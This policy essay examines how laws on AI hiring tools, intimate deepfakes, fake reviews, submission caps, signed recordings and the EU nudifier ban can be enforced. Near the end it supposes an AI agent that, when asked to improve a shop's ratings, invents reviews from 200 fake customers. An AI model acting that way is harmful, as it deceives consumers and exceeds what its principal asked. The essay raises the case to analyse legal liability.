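- The employer uses the output to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, including a person's judgement.

An employer can fall outside the second condition without changing any hiring decisions. Suppose it gives the tool's score 30% of the weight, an interview 25%, experience 25% and education 20%. The score has the largest weight, so the law applies. If the employer combines experience and education into one criterion called "background", worth 45%, the score no longer has the largest weight. Every candidate's total stays the same, but the employer no longer has to notify anyone.

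### What a missing notice means

*Null Compliance* (2024), by Wright and colleagues, measured how many employers were visibly complying in the law's first months. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students acted as job seekers and searched the websites, LinkedIn pages and Indeed pages of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers then checked the students' findings. Only 18 employers had published an audit and 13 a notice. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had published an audit and 12 a notice.

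Wright and colleagues give seven possible reasons for finding nothing, some of them innocent, so these figures do not show that about 95% of employers were breaking the law.

| Why a search might find nothing | Is the employer breaking the law? |
|---|---|
| It uses no hiring tool of this kind | No |
| It uses one but has decided that the law does not cover it | Only if it is wrong |
| It notifies candidates by email or post | No, as far as the notice is concerned |
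| It published the documents somewhere hard to find | Possibly |
| It has never heard of the law | Yes, if the law covers its tool |
| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it is already using the tool |
| It has an audit but chose not to publish it | Yes |

The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider can count employers that comply but not those that violate the law. Nobody outside the companies knows how many of the 267 employers the law covered. If it covered 10% of them, the 12 notices would mean that about 45% of covered employers had posted one, but if it covered 60%, only 7.5% had.

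Consumer Reports emailed the employers on the researchers' behalf. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City, and Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found other employers abandoning them too. A regulator that treated every missing notice as a violation would wrongly accuse employers that had stopped using the tools because of the law. Another employer published an audit with a disclaimer that its tool wasn't covered, so a published audit does not prove that the law applied.

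The sample was mostly employers that hire Cornell graduates. The students did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that candidates receive only after applying. The count was also low outside this sample. Gerchick et al. (2025) collected every public audit they could find by November 2024 and found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies.

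The published audits are also suspiciously favourable. They report impact ratios, which divide one group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues examined were that low. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market fall short, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then not published it. Employers have a financial reason to withhold a bad result. The law sets no minimum ratio, but a low one could help rejected candidates sue, which might cost more than the city's fine of up to $1,500 a day.

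A good ratio can also hide problems, because the city lets auditors pool data across positions and employers. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) warns that pooling blurs differences between positions. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for each of two jobs. The tool selects 50 men and 30 women for one, and 30 men and 50 women for the other. Each job has a ratio of 0.6, but the pooled ratio is a perfect 1.

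### Enforcement by complaint

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mainly by responding to complaints, but rejected applicants often don't know that software screened them. The department received only two complaints in two years, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a software vendor's summary of the State Comptroller's audit.

The auditors examined the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. They interviewed officials, read procedures and made 12 test calls to the city's information line. DLA Piper reports that 75% of the calls were misrouted and never reached the department. Misrouting alone cannot explain the low number of complaints, because even if three quarters of all complaints had been lost this way, the two recorded would imply only about eight in total.

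The auditors also rechecked the department's review of 32 companies. The department had found one problem, while the auditors found at least 17 potential ones, in areas such as the independence of the companies' auditors and the data they used. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, explain that the companies came from lists of employers that had already published audits. The comparison is therefore strong evidence that the department read audits carelessly, but it doesn't cover employers that published none.

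The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, and that its resources limited it to a mainly complaint-driven approach. The first claim is weak reassurance, because the department had barely looked for violations. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full, and in doing so promised to interview employers and watch demonstrations of their tools. An inspector can learn more about a score's influence by watching a recruiter at work than by reading the employer's list of weights. But the department declined to create a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about.

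It may have become more willing since then. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes more aggressive enforcement under Commissioner Sam Levine, with more money and staff, though this refers to the department's work as a whole. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also requires a study of how these tools affect employees.

### Colorado and California

Colorado replaced its AI Act on 14 May 2026, after a lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI and pressure from the federal government, according to Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026). The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies when software "materially influences" an important decision about someone, such as whether to offer them a job, a loan or a home. The software's output must be more than a trivial factor in the decision, and it must affect the outcome, for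 example by ranking or scoring people. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

Even when a human is involved in the decision, a Colorado employer must give notice before using an AI tool and, within 30 days of rejecting someone, describe the part the tool played. The rejected person can then ask for "meaningful human review", as far as that is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must have training, authority to change the decision and access to the underlying evidence, and must not "default to the system output".

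California uses a narrower trigger. Its privacy regulator, the CPPA, once proposed covering technology that would "substantially facilitate" human decisions. The final rules, approved in 2025, cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces those decisions, meaning a business uses the output "without human involvement". To count as involved, a reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision (Faegre Drinker, 2025). Businesses already using such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

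The CPPA also removed references to AI from its rules. When a commenter worried that companies would claim their systems were AI and therefore exempt, the agency replied that the rules apply to any technology that meets the definition. This avoids arguments over whether a scoring formula counts as AI, but does not settle whether a person really made the decision.

| | When the rule applies | Does real human involvement exempt the company? |
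|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Software alone makes the decision, or produces a score that heavily determines it | Usually |
| New York City | The tool's output is the only factor, the largest one, or overrules another conclusion | Only if the output then meets none of these conditions |
| Colorado, from 2027 | The output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome | No |
| California | The business uses the output without human involvement | Yes |

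National Law Review notes that a California business can keep using the technology without these burdens if people are sufficiently involved. Defenders of the exemption can say it is meant to reward companies that employ competent reviewers and give them time. A company has less reason to pay for human involvement if the law ignores it. But the exemption works as intended only if the regulator can distinguish those reviewers from people who simply click "approve".

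### A recruiter who agrees 98% of the time

Suppose a tool ranks 1,000 applicants and recommends interviewing those above a certain rank and rejecting the rest. A recruiter confirms 980 recommendations and reverses 20, typically spending four seconds on each. Colorado's law would almost certainly apply, because the ranking affected who got an interview. Whether California's law applied would depend on what the recruiter did in those four seconds.

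The recruiter reverses 2% of the tool's recommendations. This low override rate could mean that the recruiter is rubber-stamping, or that the recruiter is careful and the tool is very good. If the recruiter properly considers a share *m* of the files, approves the rest unread, and disagrees with the tool on a share *d* of those considered, the override rate is *m* × *d*. The rate would be 2% for a recruiter who considers every file and disagrees on 2% of them, and also for one who considers 10% of the files and disagrees on 20% of those.

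| Files properly considered | Disagreement on those files | Reversals per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2% | 20 |
| 20% | 10% | 20 |
| 10% | 20% | 20 |

The same problem affects the finding in the SCHUFA case that low scores nearly always led to refusals. That pattern could appear whether a bank simply followed the score or read every file and found the score accurate.

Review times help distinguish between these explanations. A recruiter can't read a two-page CV in four seconds, but can see in that time that an applicant for a nursing job has no nursing licence. The spread of times is therefore more informative than the typical time. A recruiter who rejects unlicensed applicants in four seconds and spends three minutes on each of the others is probably paying attention, while one who spends four seconds on every file, including the 20 reversals, probably isn't.

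Logs can also show whether the recruiter opened the CV, whether the score appeared first, and who changed the result. They may reveal that some applicants were never reviewed, which the override rate does not measure. If the screen showed only the 50 highest-ranked applicants and the recruiter approved 49 of them, the agreement rate would again be 98%, but nobody would have looked at the other 950.

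Employers and recruiters can game all of these measures once they know that a regulator is watching.

| Evidence | What it can establish | How to game it |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | How often the final decision differed from the tool's | Reverse some recommendations at random, or only where the result hardly matters |
| Review time | That the recruiter could not have read the file | Leave files open, or make the software wait before accepting a click |
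| Activity log | Which documents the recruiter opened, and when | Have every CV open automatically |
| Written reasons | What the recruiter was willing to put on record | Paste stock phrases, or have a chatbot write them |

Employers who inflate the override rate can also hurt applicants. Suppose the tool is right 98% of the time and the employer, worried about appearances, tells the recruiter to reverse another 50 recommendations at random. About 49 of those reversals will replace a good decision with a bad one. Colorado's Attorney General may adopt presumptions about when software "materially influences" a decision, and a presumption based on a high agreement rate would encourage employers to order such reversals.

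An inspector could get better evidence by having a second recruiter judge 200 of the files without seeing the tool's recommendations. If the second recruiter disagrees with the tool on 40 files (20%), we would expect a careful reviewer to reverse about 200 recommendations per 1,000 instead of 20. This comparison needs a baseline, because careful recruiters also disagree with one another. If two recruiters working without the tool differ on 15% of files, most of the 20% may be ordinary human inconsistency.

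The inspector can test the recruiter more directly by adding 50 invented applications, each with a plainly wrong recommendation, such as rejecting a well-qualified nurse for a nursing job. A recruiter who considers every file should catch nearly all of them, while one who considers a tenth of the files will catch about five. Unlike the override rate, the result does not depend on how good the tool is on real applicants. The test resembles the hidden phrases that ICML's organisers used to catch reviewers and has a similar weakness, because the employer may warn the recruiter. It also measures the recruiter's attention only during the test, so the inspector would have to repeat it without notice.

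### Logs, registers, test applications and wider duties

Most of this evidence exists only if the employer keeps records. Colorado requires companies to keep, for three years, whatever is "reasonably necessary" to demonstrate compliance. It gives software versions and change logs as examples but doesn't mention override rates or review times, so a company could keep every listed record and still be unable to show that its reviewer did anything. Specifically requiring companies to record override rates and review times would also stop them from protecting themselves by recording nothing. But timing every click puts recruiters under surveillance, and may push them to spend time on easy files that they should spend on difficult ones. Regulators could reduce this problem by asking for complete logs only from a random sample of days.

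*Beyond Explanation* (2026) sorts employment disputes involving algorithms by how much evidence the people affected could obtain. Workers or applicants had no access in disputes with Uber, Lyft and LinkedIn, and all three claims failed. Officials had full access in a federal age-discrimination case against the tutoring company iTutorGroup, which paid $365,000. These cases don't prove that access decides who wins, because arbitration clauses blocked the Uber and Lyft claims, and parties with strong cases may be more likely to obtain evidence.

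If every employer had to register its hiring software, whatever weight it gave the results, the city would know which employers to question about missing notices. Registers that rely on self-reporting have gaps, as City & State (2026) reports of New York City's inventory of the AI tools its own agencies use. Vendors could provide an independent check by listing their customers, much as employers report wages to the tax office. Wright and colleagues note that the city has power over employers within its borders but not over vendors based elsewhere, so a state or federal law might have to require these lists. The lists would also miss tools that employers build themselves, and they would not show how much any employer relied on a score.

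A tester can check for discrimination without the employer's cooperation by sending pairs of applications that differ in one characteristic, such as age, and comparing the responses. An applicant exposed iTutorGroup this way by reapplying with a later date of birth and getting an interview. The company had programmed its software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over.

Detecting subtler discrimination requires far more applications. If an employer contacts 30% of one group and 15% of the other, a tester needs about 125 applications from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the rates are 25% and 23%, the tester needs about 7,000 from each, more than most employers would receive without noticing. Fake applications also waste recruiters' time and may take interviews from real people.

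A test of this kind shows how an employer treats people, but usually not whether software or a person was responsible. Testers could look for signs of software by varying things a recruiter would hardly notice, such as the file format or the exact wording of a skill. The timing of a reply can also be a clue. Derek Mobley, who is suing the hiring-software company Workday for discrimination, received one rejection at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after applying. But an employer could easily hide that clue by delaying its emails until office hours.

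Lawmakers could also drop the threshold and apply duties at any level of human involvement. Article 26(11) of the EU's AI Act does this for certain high-risk systems, requiring companies to tell people when a system makes or helps make decisions about them. Its start date has been part of the EU's wider renegotiation of the Act. Digital Policy Alert records a provisional agreement in May 2026 on fixed dates and a vote in Parliament in June. Illinois' draft phrase, "influence or facilitate", would be similarly broad.

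If using the tool is enough to trigger the rule, an employer gains nothing by renaming its criteria or adding a reviewer who only clicks to approve. An inspector needs to prove only that the employer used the tool, which invoices and software accounts can show. However, nearly every large employer would have to send notices, and applicants who see one on every advertisement may stop reading them. An annual bias audit would also be a heavy burden for a small firm that uses software only to sort applications by date.

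Lawmakers can limit that cost by attaching only cheap duties, such as registration, basic records and a short notice, to any use of a tool that scores or ranks people. They could reserve audits for employers that use such tools on many applicants, since an inspector can count applicants more easily than measure a recruiter's attention. Employers would still have no reason to keep competent reviewers unless the right to human review after a rejection gave them one. Colorado grants that right, but it budgeted $46,190 and expected to need 0.4 of a full-time post to enforce the law in its first year. That will not fund many unannounced tests of whether reviewers are paying attention.

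## Rules that do not ask whether AI was used

A recruiter who rejects every woman aged 55 or over does the same harm as iTutorGroup's software did. Some critics of AI-specific rules conclude that lawmakers should forbid the harm and ignore how it came about, much as Linus Torvalds argued about bad code. The argument has three premises:

1. The harm is the same whether a person or an AI system caused it.
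2. An authority can prove the harm without finding out where the item or decision came from.
3. The authority can deal with each case in time and at a cost it can afford.

If all three premises are true, a rule aimed at the harm covers every case that matters, and nobody needs a detector. But each premise has exceptions. Premise 1 is false for informed choice, because a buyer who wants a picture made by a human objects to the AI origin itself. Premise 2 often fails for impersonation, because an authority can't show that a recording of a politician is fake without deciding whether the politician said the words, which is close to asking whether AI made the recording. Premise 3 fails when AI output is mass-produced. One AI-written patch may take no longer to review than a human one, but reviewers cannot keep up with ten thousand.

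### Intimate images and fake reviews

The U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) covers intimate images published without the consent of the person shown. Since May 2026, online platforms have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. The requester must identify the image, state a good-faith belief that the person shown did not consent, and provide a signature and contact details. They do not have to say whether the image is real, so neither the victim nor the platform has to establish how it was made.

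The Act's criminal provisions distinguish real images from "digital forgeries", which a reasonable person could not tell from authentic ones. Forgeries include images made with any software, so using ordinary photo-editing tools is no defence. The maximum sentence for publishing either type is two years if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a minor. For threats to publish, the maximum is lower if the image is forged (18 months for an adult victim and 30 months for a minor), so a prosecutor in a blackmail case still has a reason to find out whether the image is real.

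Prosecutors could charge both offences in the alternative, but jurors who are sure that one of them happened might convict on neither if they are unsure which. The victim can usually settle the question by testifying that they never posed for such a picture, although someone filmed by a hidden camera may not know it. The distinction also matters in private lawsuits. NAAG's *Congress’s Attempt to Criminalize Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery* explains that a 2022 law lets victims sue over real images, and that courts may infer from the separate offences that Congress did not mean the 2022 law to cover forgeries.

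For platforms, the hidden fact is whether the person consented. They have little reason to investigate, because the Act protects them if they remove in good faith an apparently unlawful image that turns out to be lawful. A platform that leaves an image up can face a civil penalty of up to $53,088 per violation. If regulators pursued every failure, a platform that was 99% sure a request was bogus would still expect to lose up to $531 by refusing it, which is probably more than the post is worth to the platform. The Act also gives the person who posted the image no procedure for objecting. Miers (2025), in *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, accepts that the harm is serious but calls the law "a weapon of mass censorship".

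The FTC (2026), the US consumer protection agency, enforces the removal duty. It opened a website for complaints and reminded 15 large platforms of their obligations. It also warned 12 "nudify" websites, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes, according to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites* (2026). In its template for those letters, the FTC objects that the site gives people no way to request removal, which an official can check by visiting the site.

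The FTC's rule on fake reviews, in force since October 2024, comes closer to applying regardless of how a text was written. It prohibits businesses from creating or selling reviews by people who do not exist or who never used the product. A customer can have a chatbot polish an honest review without breaking the rule, but an employee who invents a customer breaks it even if no AI was used. The FTC therefore does not have to separate polishing from generating, which took the European Commission pages of examples.

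Investigators can compare reviews with sales records, which are better evidence than writing style. But sellers have learned to manipulate these records by posting cheap parcels to strangers, so that a fake review appears to come from a real buyer. Targeting the software instead has proved difficult, because tools that write reviews have honest uses and the existence of one proves little about any particular review. In 2024 the FTC took action against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce detailed reviews from very little input, but it set the resulting order aside in December 2025.

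### One test for every hiring method

American employment law already has a rule that applies whether or not an employer uses AI. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, an employer can be liable if any "particular employment practice" disproportionately excludes people of one race, sex, religion or national origin, unless the practice is job-related and necessary for the business. Federal guidelines from 1978 applied the 0.8 impact ratio to interviews and application forms as well as tests. An employer cannot avoid Title VII by claiming that a recruiter made the decision, as many can under New York City's hiring law.

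The employer must still keep records of who applied and who was selected, and there must be enough applicants for the ratio to be meaningful. Suppose an employer treats everyone equally and each applicant has a 30% chance of selection. With 1,000 men and 1,000 women, the chance that the ratio falls below 0.8 by luck is about 0.1%. With ten of each, it is about 76%. A rule that applied the ratio mechanically to every small business would wrongly flag most of those that treat applicants equally, so regulators would have to exempt small samples or pool several years of data.

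A universal test also protects people only from the harm it measures. It does not require anyone to tell rejected applicants that software scored them, or to give them a way to correct a mistake in their file. Its enforcement also depends on political support. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against unintentional discrimination of this kind, which leaves more of the enforcement to private lawsuits.

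### Caps on volume and computing power

In July 2025 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of America's medical research, announced that it would not consider applications that AI had substantially developed, and that it would accept no more than six applications a year from any lead researcher. Some researchers had submitted more than 40 in a single round. Officials can easily count a researcher's applications, but they would struggle to prove that AI had substantially developed one.

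Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, gives a mathematical argument for such caps. An institution's workload is the number of submissions multiplied by the time each takes to review. If that workload grows by 30% a year, a one-time doubling of reviewing capacity delays overload by only 2.6 years (ln 2 / ln 1.3). A binding cap stops the number of submissions from growing, so the workload can then grow only if reviews take longer. Naito reports that in 2026 the preprint site arXiv limited each submitter to two submissions a month.

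People adapt to whatever an institution counts. They can get around a cap by opening more accounts, unless the institution checks identities, or by putting a colleague's name on a seventh application when the limit is six. After the European Patent Office began charging more for long lists of claims in 2008, applicants filed fewer claims but kept the same breadth of protection. Naito therefore proposes scoring several features at once, such as claims, pages and references, by dividing each by the median for its field and multiplying the results. Features below the median count as 1, so that a short text cannot offset a large number of claims. An application with twice the median number of claims, pages and references scores 8. One with ten times the median number of claims but very few pages and references scores 10.

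Submissions with high scores would wait longer, and the wait would use up a verified person's time. Naito prefers this to a fee because a fee large enough to deter a rich company would exclude many other people. But AI can help applicants rewrite documents to lower their scores, and Naito expects applicants eventually to game every feature that can be counted. In simulations with assumed values, the whole design delays overload by a median of three years compared with strengthening supervision alone. In most of the simulations, that advantage disappears if the effect on workload fades within about six years.

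A cap on applications restricts an honest researcher with seven good ideas as much as someone with seven AI-written applications, and it does nothing about a person who submits a single AI-written one. A generous cap per account also does nothing about people who stay under it. In 2023 Amazon limited authors to publishing three new e-books a day on its self-publishing service, which still allows more than 1,000 a year.

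Lawmakers also use computing power as a proxy for a model's capabilities. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer can calculate this figure from its own records, and it is far easier to agree on than whether a model is "dangerous". The figure becomes less informative as developers learn to build equally capable models with less computation, and it does not help determine whether one of those models wrote a particular essay.

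### Supervised examinations

A university can avoid asking who wrote an essay by watching the student write it. Since 2025 the University of Sydney has divided its assessments into "secure" ones, supervised in person, and "open" ones, where students may generally use AI, so it no longer has to enforce a ban on AI in work done at home. The accountancy body ACCA stopped offering most of its exams remotely in March 2026 because its safeguards could not keep up with cheating.

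An invigilator still has to detect cheating, but a phone under a desk is much easier to see than a chatbot's influence on a paragraph. A two-hour examination for 300 students, with one invigilator for every 30, takes 20 hours of staff time, while questioning each student for 20 minutes would take 100 hours. Some students will still cheat undetected with smart glasses or a hidden earpiece, but they have to risk being seen by an invigilator.

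The bigger drawback of supervision is that it limits what teachers can assess. Students can't write a dissertation in a two-hour examination, and timed examinations reward speed and calm, which puts some disabled students and second-language writers at a disadvantage. Supervision removes the false accusations, but some students who understand the subject well may still get unfairly low marks. For long projects, a short supervised discussion of the finished work is a reasonable compromise, despite the limits of oral questioning.

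### Proving that a recording is genuine

A photographer whose camera signs each picture can prove that it came from the camera, instead of having to prove that AI wasn't used. The camera uses the same signed metadata that AI providers attach to synthetic files. Leica sold the first camera with this feature in 2023, and Sony, Nikon and Canon have added it to some of theirs. Google's Pixel 10 phones, released in 2025, sign photographs by default. Publishers can sign files too. In 2024, the BBC began attaching such records to some of the material its journalists had verified.

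In September 2025 a photographer found that a Nikon camera's multiple-exposure mode could be used to put a valid signature on a picture the camera had not taken. Nikon suspended the service and revoked the certificates it had issued, so honest photographers lost their proof too. A simpler trick is to photograph a screen showing an AI picture. The signature is then valid because the camera did take a photograph. Sony tries to prevent this by recording depth, since a screen is flat, but no signature can show whether the people in front of the camera were acting.

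As more people get cameras that sign their recordings, people without them are at a greater disadvantage. Suppose a court or newsroom receives 1,000 recordings, 900 of them genuine, and nobody can sign a fake.

| Share of genuine recordings with a signature | Unsigned and genuine | Unsigned and fake | Chance that an unsigned recording is genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 810 | 100 | 89% |
| 50% | 450 | 100 | 82% |
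| 95% | 45 | 100 | 31% |

A missing signature means almost nothing at 10% adoption, but at 95%, a tenant who films a landlord on an old phone will probably not be believed, even though the recording is just as genuine. The same is true of a witness whose messaging app removed the signature. A protester may have good reasons to remove it if the record reveals when and where the picture was taken. Authorities can treat a valid signature as strong evidence without treating its absence as suspicious, but this becomes harder to justify as signatures become normal.

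### The EU's ban on nudifiers

On 2 December 2026 the EU began to prohibit AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, or child sexual abuse material. This rule is specific to AI, but it applies to a product on sale instead of a finished picture, so nobody has to examine an image and infer which tool made it.

Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, quotes the two tests for providers. A provider breaks the law if its system is intended to make such material. A provider also breaks the law if such output is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", users can get it without significant technical changes, and the system lacks adequate safeguards. Users break the law only if they use a system in order to make such material. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, more than twice the maximum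 for failing to mark or label AI content.

An inspector can test for intended purpose by uploading a photograph of a willing colleague and seeing whether the website asks for proof of consent. Chatbots and general image generators are harder to test because their filters may fail only occasionally. If a filter fails in 1% of attempts, 300 independent attempts have a 95% chance of exposing at least one failure. Whether that rate is acceptable is a matter of judgement. The recitals to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) accept measures that match the state of the art and "sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such output.

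A banned product can stay online even when regulators can test it. *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) describes research for Green members of the European Parliament, which found that nine of the ten most popular nudify sites were still accessible in the EU on the afternoon the ban began. The ten sites had more than 38 million visits in October, over six million of them from the EU. The only site that appeared to be gone was governed by Estonian law. One afternoon is too short to judge enforcement, but the pattern suggests that authorities will have the most trouble reaching sites based outside the EU.

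Pressure on other companies may help. The European Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they keep nudify tools from spreading. A year earlier, the Dutch organisation Offlimits found no dedicated nudify apps in Apple's or Google's stores, though search engines led straight to the websites (*10 Nudify websites examined*, 2025). Three sites withdrew from Australia after an official warning, according to Al Jazeera's *Australia clamps downs on ‘nudify’ sites used for AI-generated child abuse* (2025).

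Open models are a larger gap. The Next Web reports that AI Forensics audited small image tools on the model-sharing site Hugging Face and found that only 3% moderated their own output. Closing one app leaves its model available to other apps. Köver (2026) explains in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* that a person who strips the safeguards from an open model becomes responsible for the modified system. That is sensible, but an authority can test only the systems it can find, and it cannot find one running on a home computer.

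A ban on products can also be too broad. Elon Musk's xAI sued in July 2026 to block Minnesota's ban on nudification technology, and Masnick (2026), who condemns the apps, calls the law "ridiculously overbroad". The EU's drafters tried to avoid this problem by excluding cartoons and partial nudity that reveals no intimate parts, and by allowing developers to build general image-making ability if they add adequate safeguards.

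### Rules and standards

Kaplow's 1992 article *Rules Versus Standards* helps compare these designs. A rule, such as a speed limit, settles what the law requires before people act, while a standard, such as "drive at a reasonable speed", leaves a court to settle it afterwards. Rules cost more to write, but standards cost more each time someone interprets or applies them. Suppose a precise rule costs €2 million more to draft than a standard and saves €500 for each person who would otherwise need legal advice. The rule breaks even once 4,000 such people have relied on it. If new technology forces officials to rewrite it every two years, it needs 4,000 users in each two-year period.

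The NIH's limit of six applications is a rule that thousands of researchers consult. The requirement for "reasonable and adequate" safeguards against intimate images is a standard, which suits a smaller number of providers whose techniques change quickly. The TAKE IT DOWN Act combines a rule, the 48-hour deadline for platforms, with a standard, the exception in its criminal provisions for images that are "a matter of public concern".

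People often criticize rules for catching harmless conduct (over-inclusion) or missing harmful conduct (under-inclusion). Kaplow points out that much of this happens because the rules are simple, and that a rule can be as detailed as a standard. The NIH, for example, could let people who run large laboratories submit extra applications. But each exception makes the rule harder to administer and gives applicants another category to try to qualify for.

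| Design | Over-inclusion | Under-inclusion | Main cost | How people game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal of intimate images | Lawful images that platforms remove to be safe | Images nobody reports | Victims must find and report them | Repost an altered copy, or file false requests |
| Ban on fake reviews | Little | Fakes that nobody investigates | Checking sales records | Create sham purchases |
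| Discrimination test for all hiring | Small employers with unlucky numbers | Unexplained or mistaken rejections | Records for every method | Pool jobs so that differences cancel out |
| Cap on submissions | Prolific honest people | A single bad submission | Identity checks | Borrow names, or submit longer documents |
| Supervised examination | Students who work badly under time pressure | Skills that need weeks to show | Rooms and staff | Hidden devices |
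| Signed recordings | Genuine recordings without a signature | Staged scenes | Cameras and secure keys | Photograph a screen |
| Ban on nudifiers | General tools with imperfect filters | Models that people run privately | Testing and tracing providers | Move abroad or change the site's name |

The fake-review rule is the least over-inclusive because its trigger is almost identical to the harm. Caps and examinations are the easiest to enforce, but they burden many people who have done nothing wrong. All of these designs still require evidence. Each replaces AI origin with another fact, and the replacement is worthwhile only if that fact is easier to prove. Sales and attendance in an examination room are much easier to prove than AI origin, but consent often isn't.

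### Why lawmakers might still ask about AI

Defenders of AI-specific rules can point first to scale. The EU's lawmakers wrote that nudification systems "enable abuse at scale". If just one in ten of October's EU visits to the ten sites produced an image, users made more than 600,000 images that month. At ten minutes per image, finding and reporting them all would take 100,000 hours, mostly of the victims' time. Shutting down one generator prevents every image it would have made, whereas a removal duty cannot start until someone publishes an image and the victim finds it.

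Users of X generated large numbers of sexualised deepfakes after its chatbot Grok gained picture-editing features in late December 2025. *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain* (Seck and Maier, 2026) describes the episode as a test of the EU's legal framework. Michael McNamara, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators, told Euronews (2026) that people saw a gap in the law. Privacy and transparency rules covered what someone did with an image but not the sale of a tool for making it.

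Many harm-based rules also require proof of what somebody knew or intended, and automation can leave nobody with the necessary state of mind. The TAKE IT DOWN Act's criminal offences, for example, apply to people who "knowingly" publish an image. Suppose a shop manager tells an AI agent to improve the shop's ratings, and the agent writes reviews from 200 invented customers. The manager can deny having asked for fake reviews, and the developer can deny knowing about the shop. For intimate images, the EU's ban avoids this problem because it depends on whether the provider's system foreseeably produces them, which an inspector can test without proving what anybody knew or intended. Courts can also hold a business responsible for what its agent does without any AI-specific rule, as they do when an employee causes harm. This works for the shop, but less well when the only people involved are an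 anonymous user and a foreign provider.

The most persuasive argument for labels and notices is that people who have to vote, buy or appeal need information before the deadline. If a fake recording of a candidate appears the evening before an election, a court judgment months later cannot change the result, and even a 48-hour removal deadline would expire after the polls had closed. Similarly, a ban on discrimination helps rejected applicants only if they suspect discrimination. A label or notice could reach these people in time. But the forger of an election recording is unlikely to add one, so the voter's best hope is a mark that the AI provider's system added automatically and the forger failed to remove.
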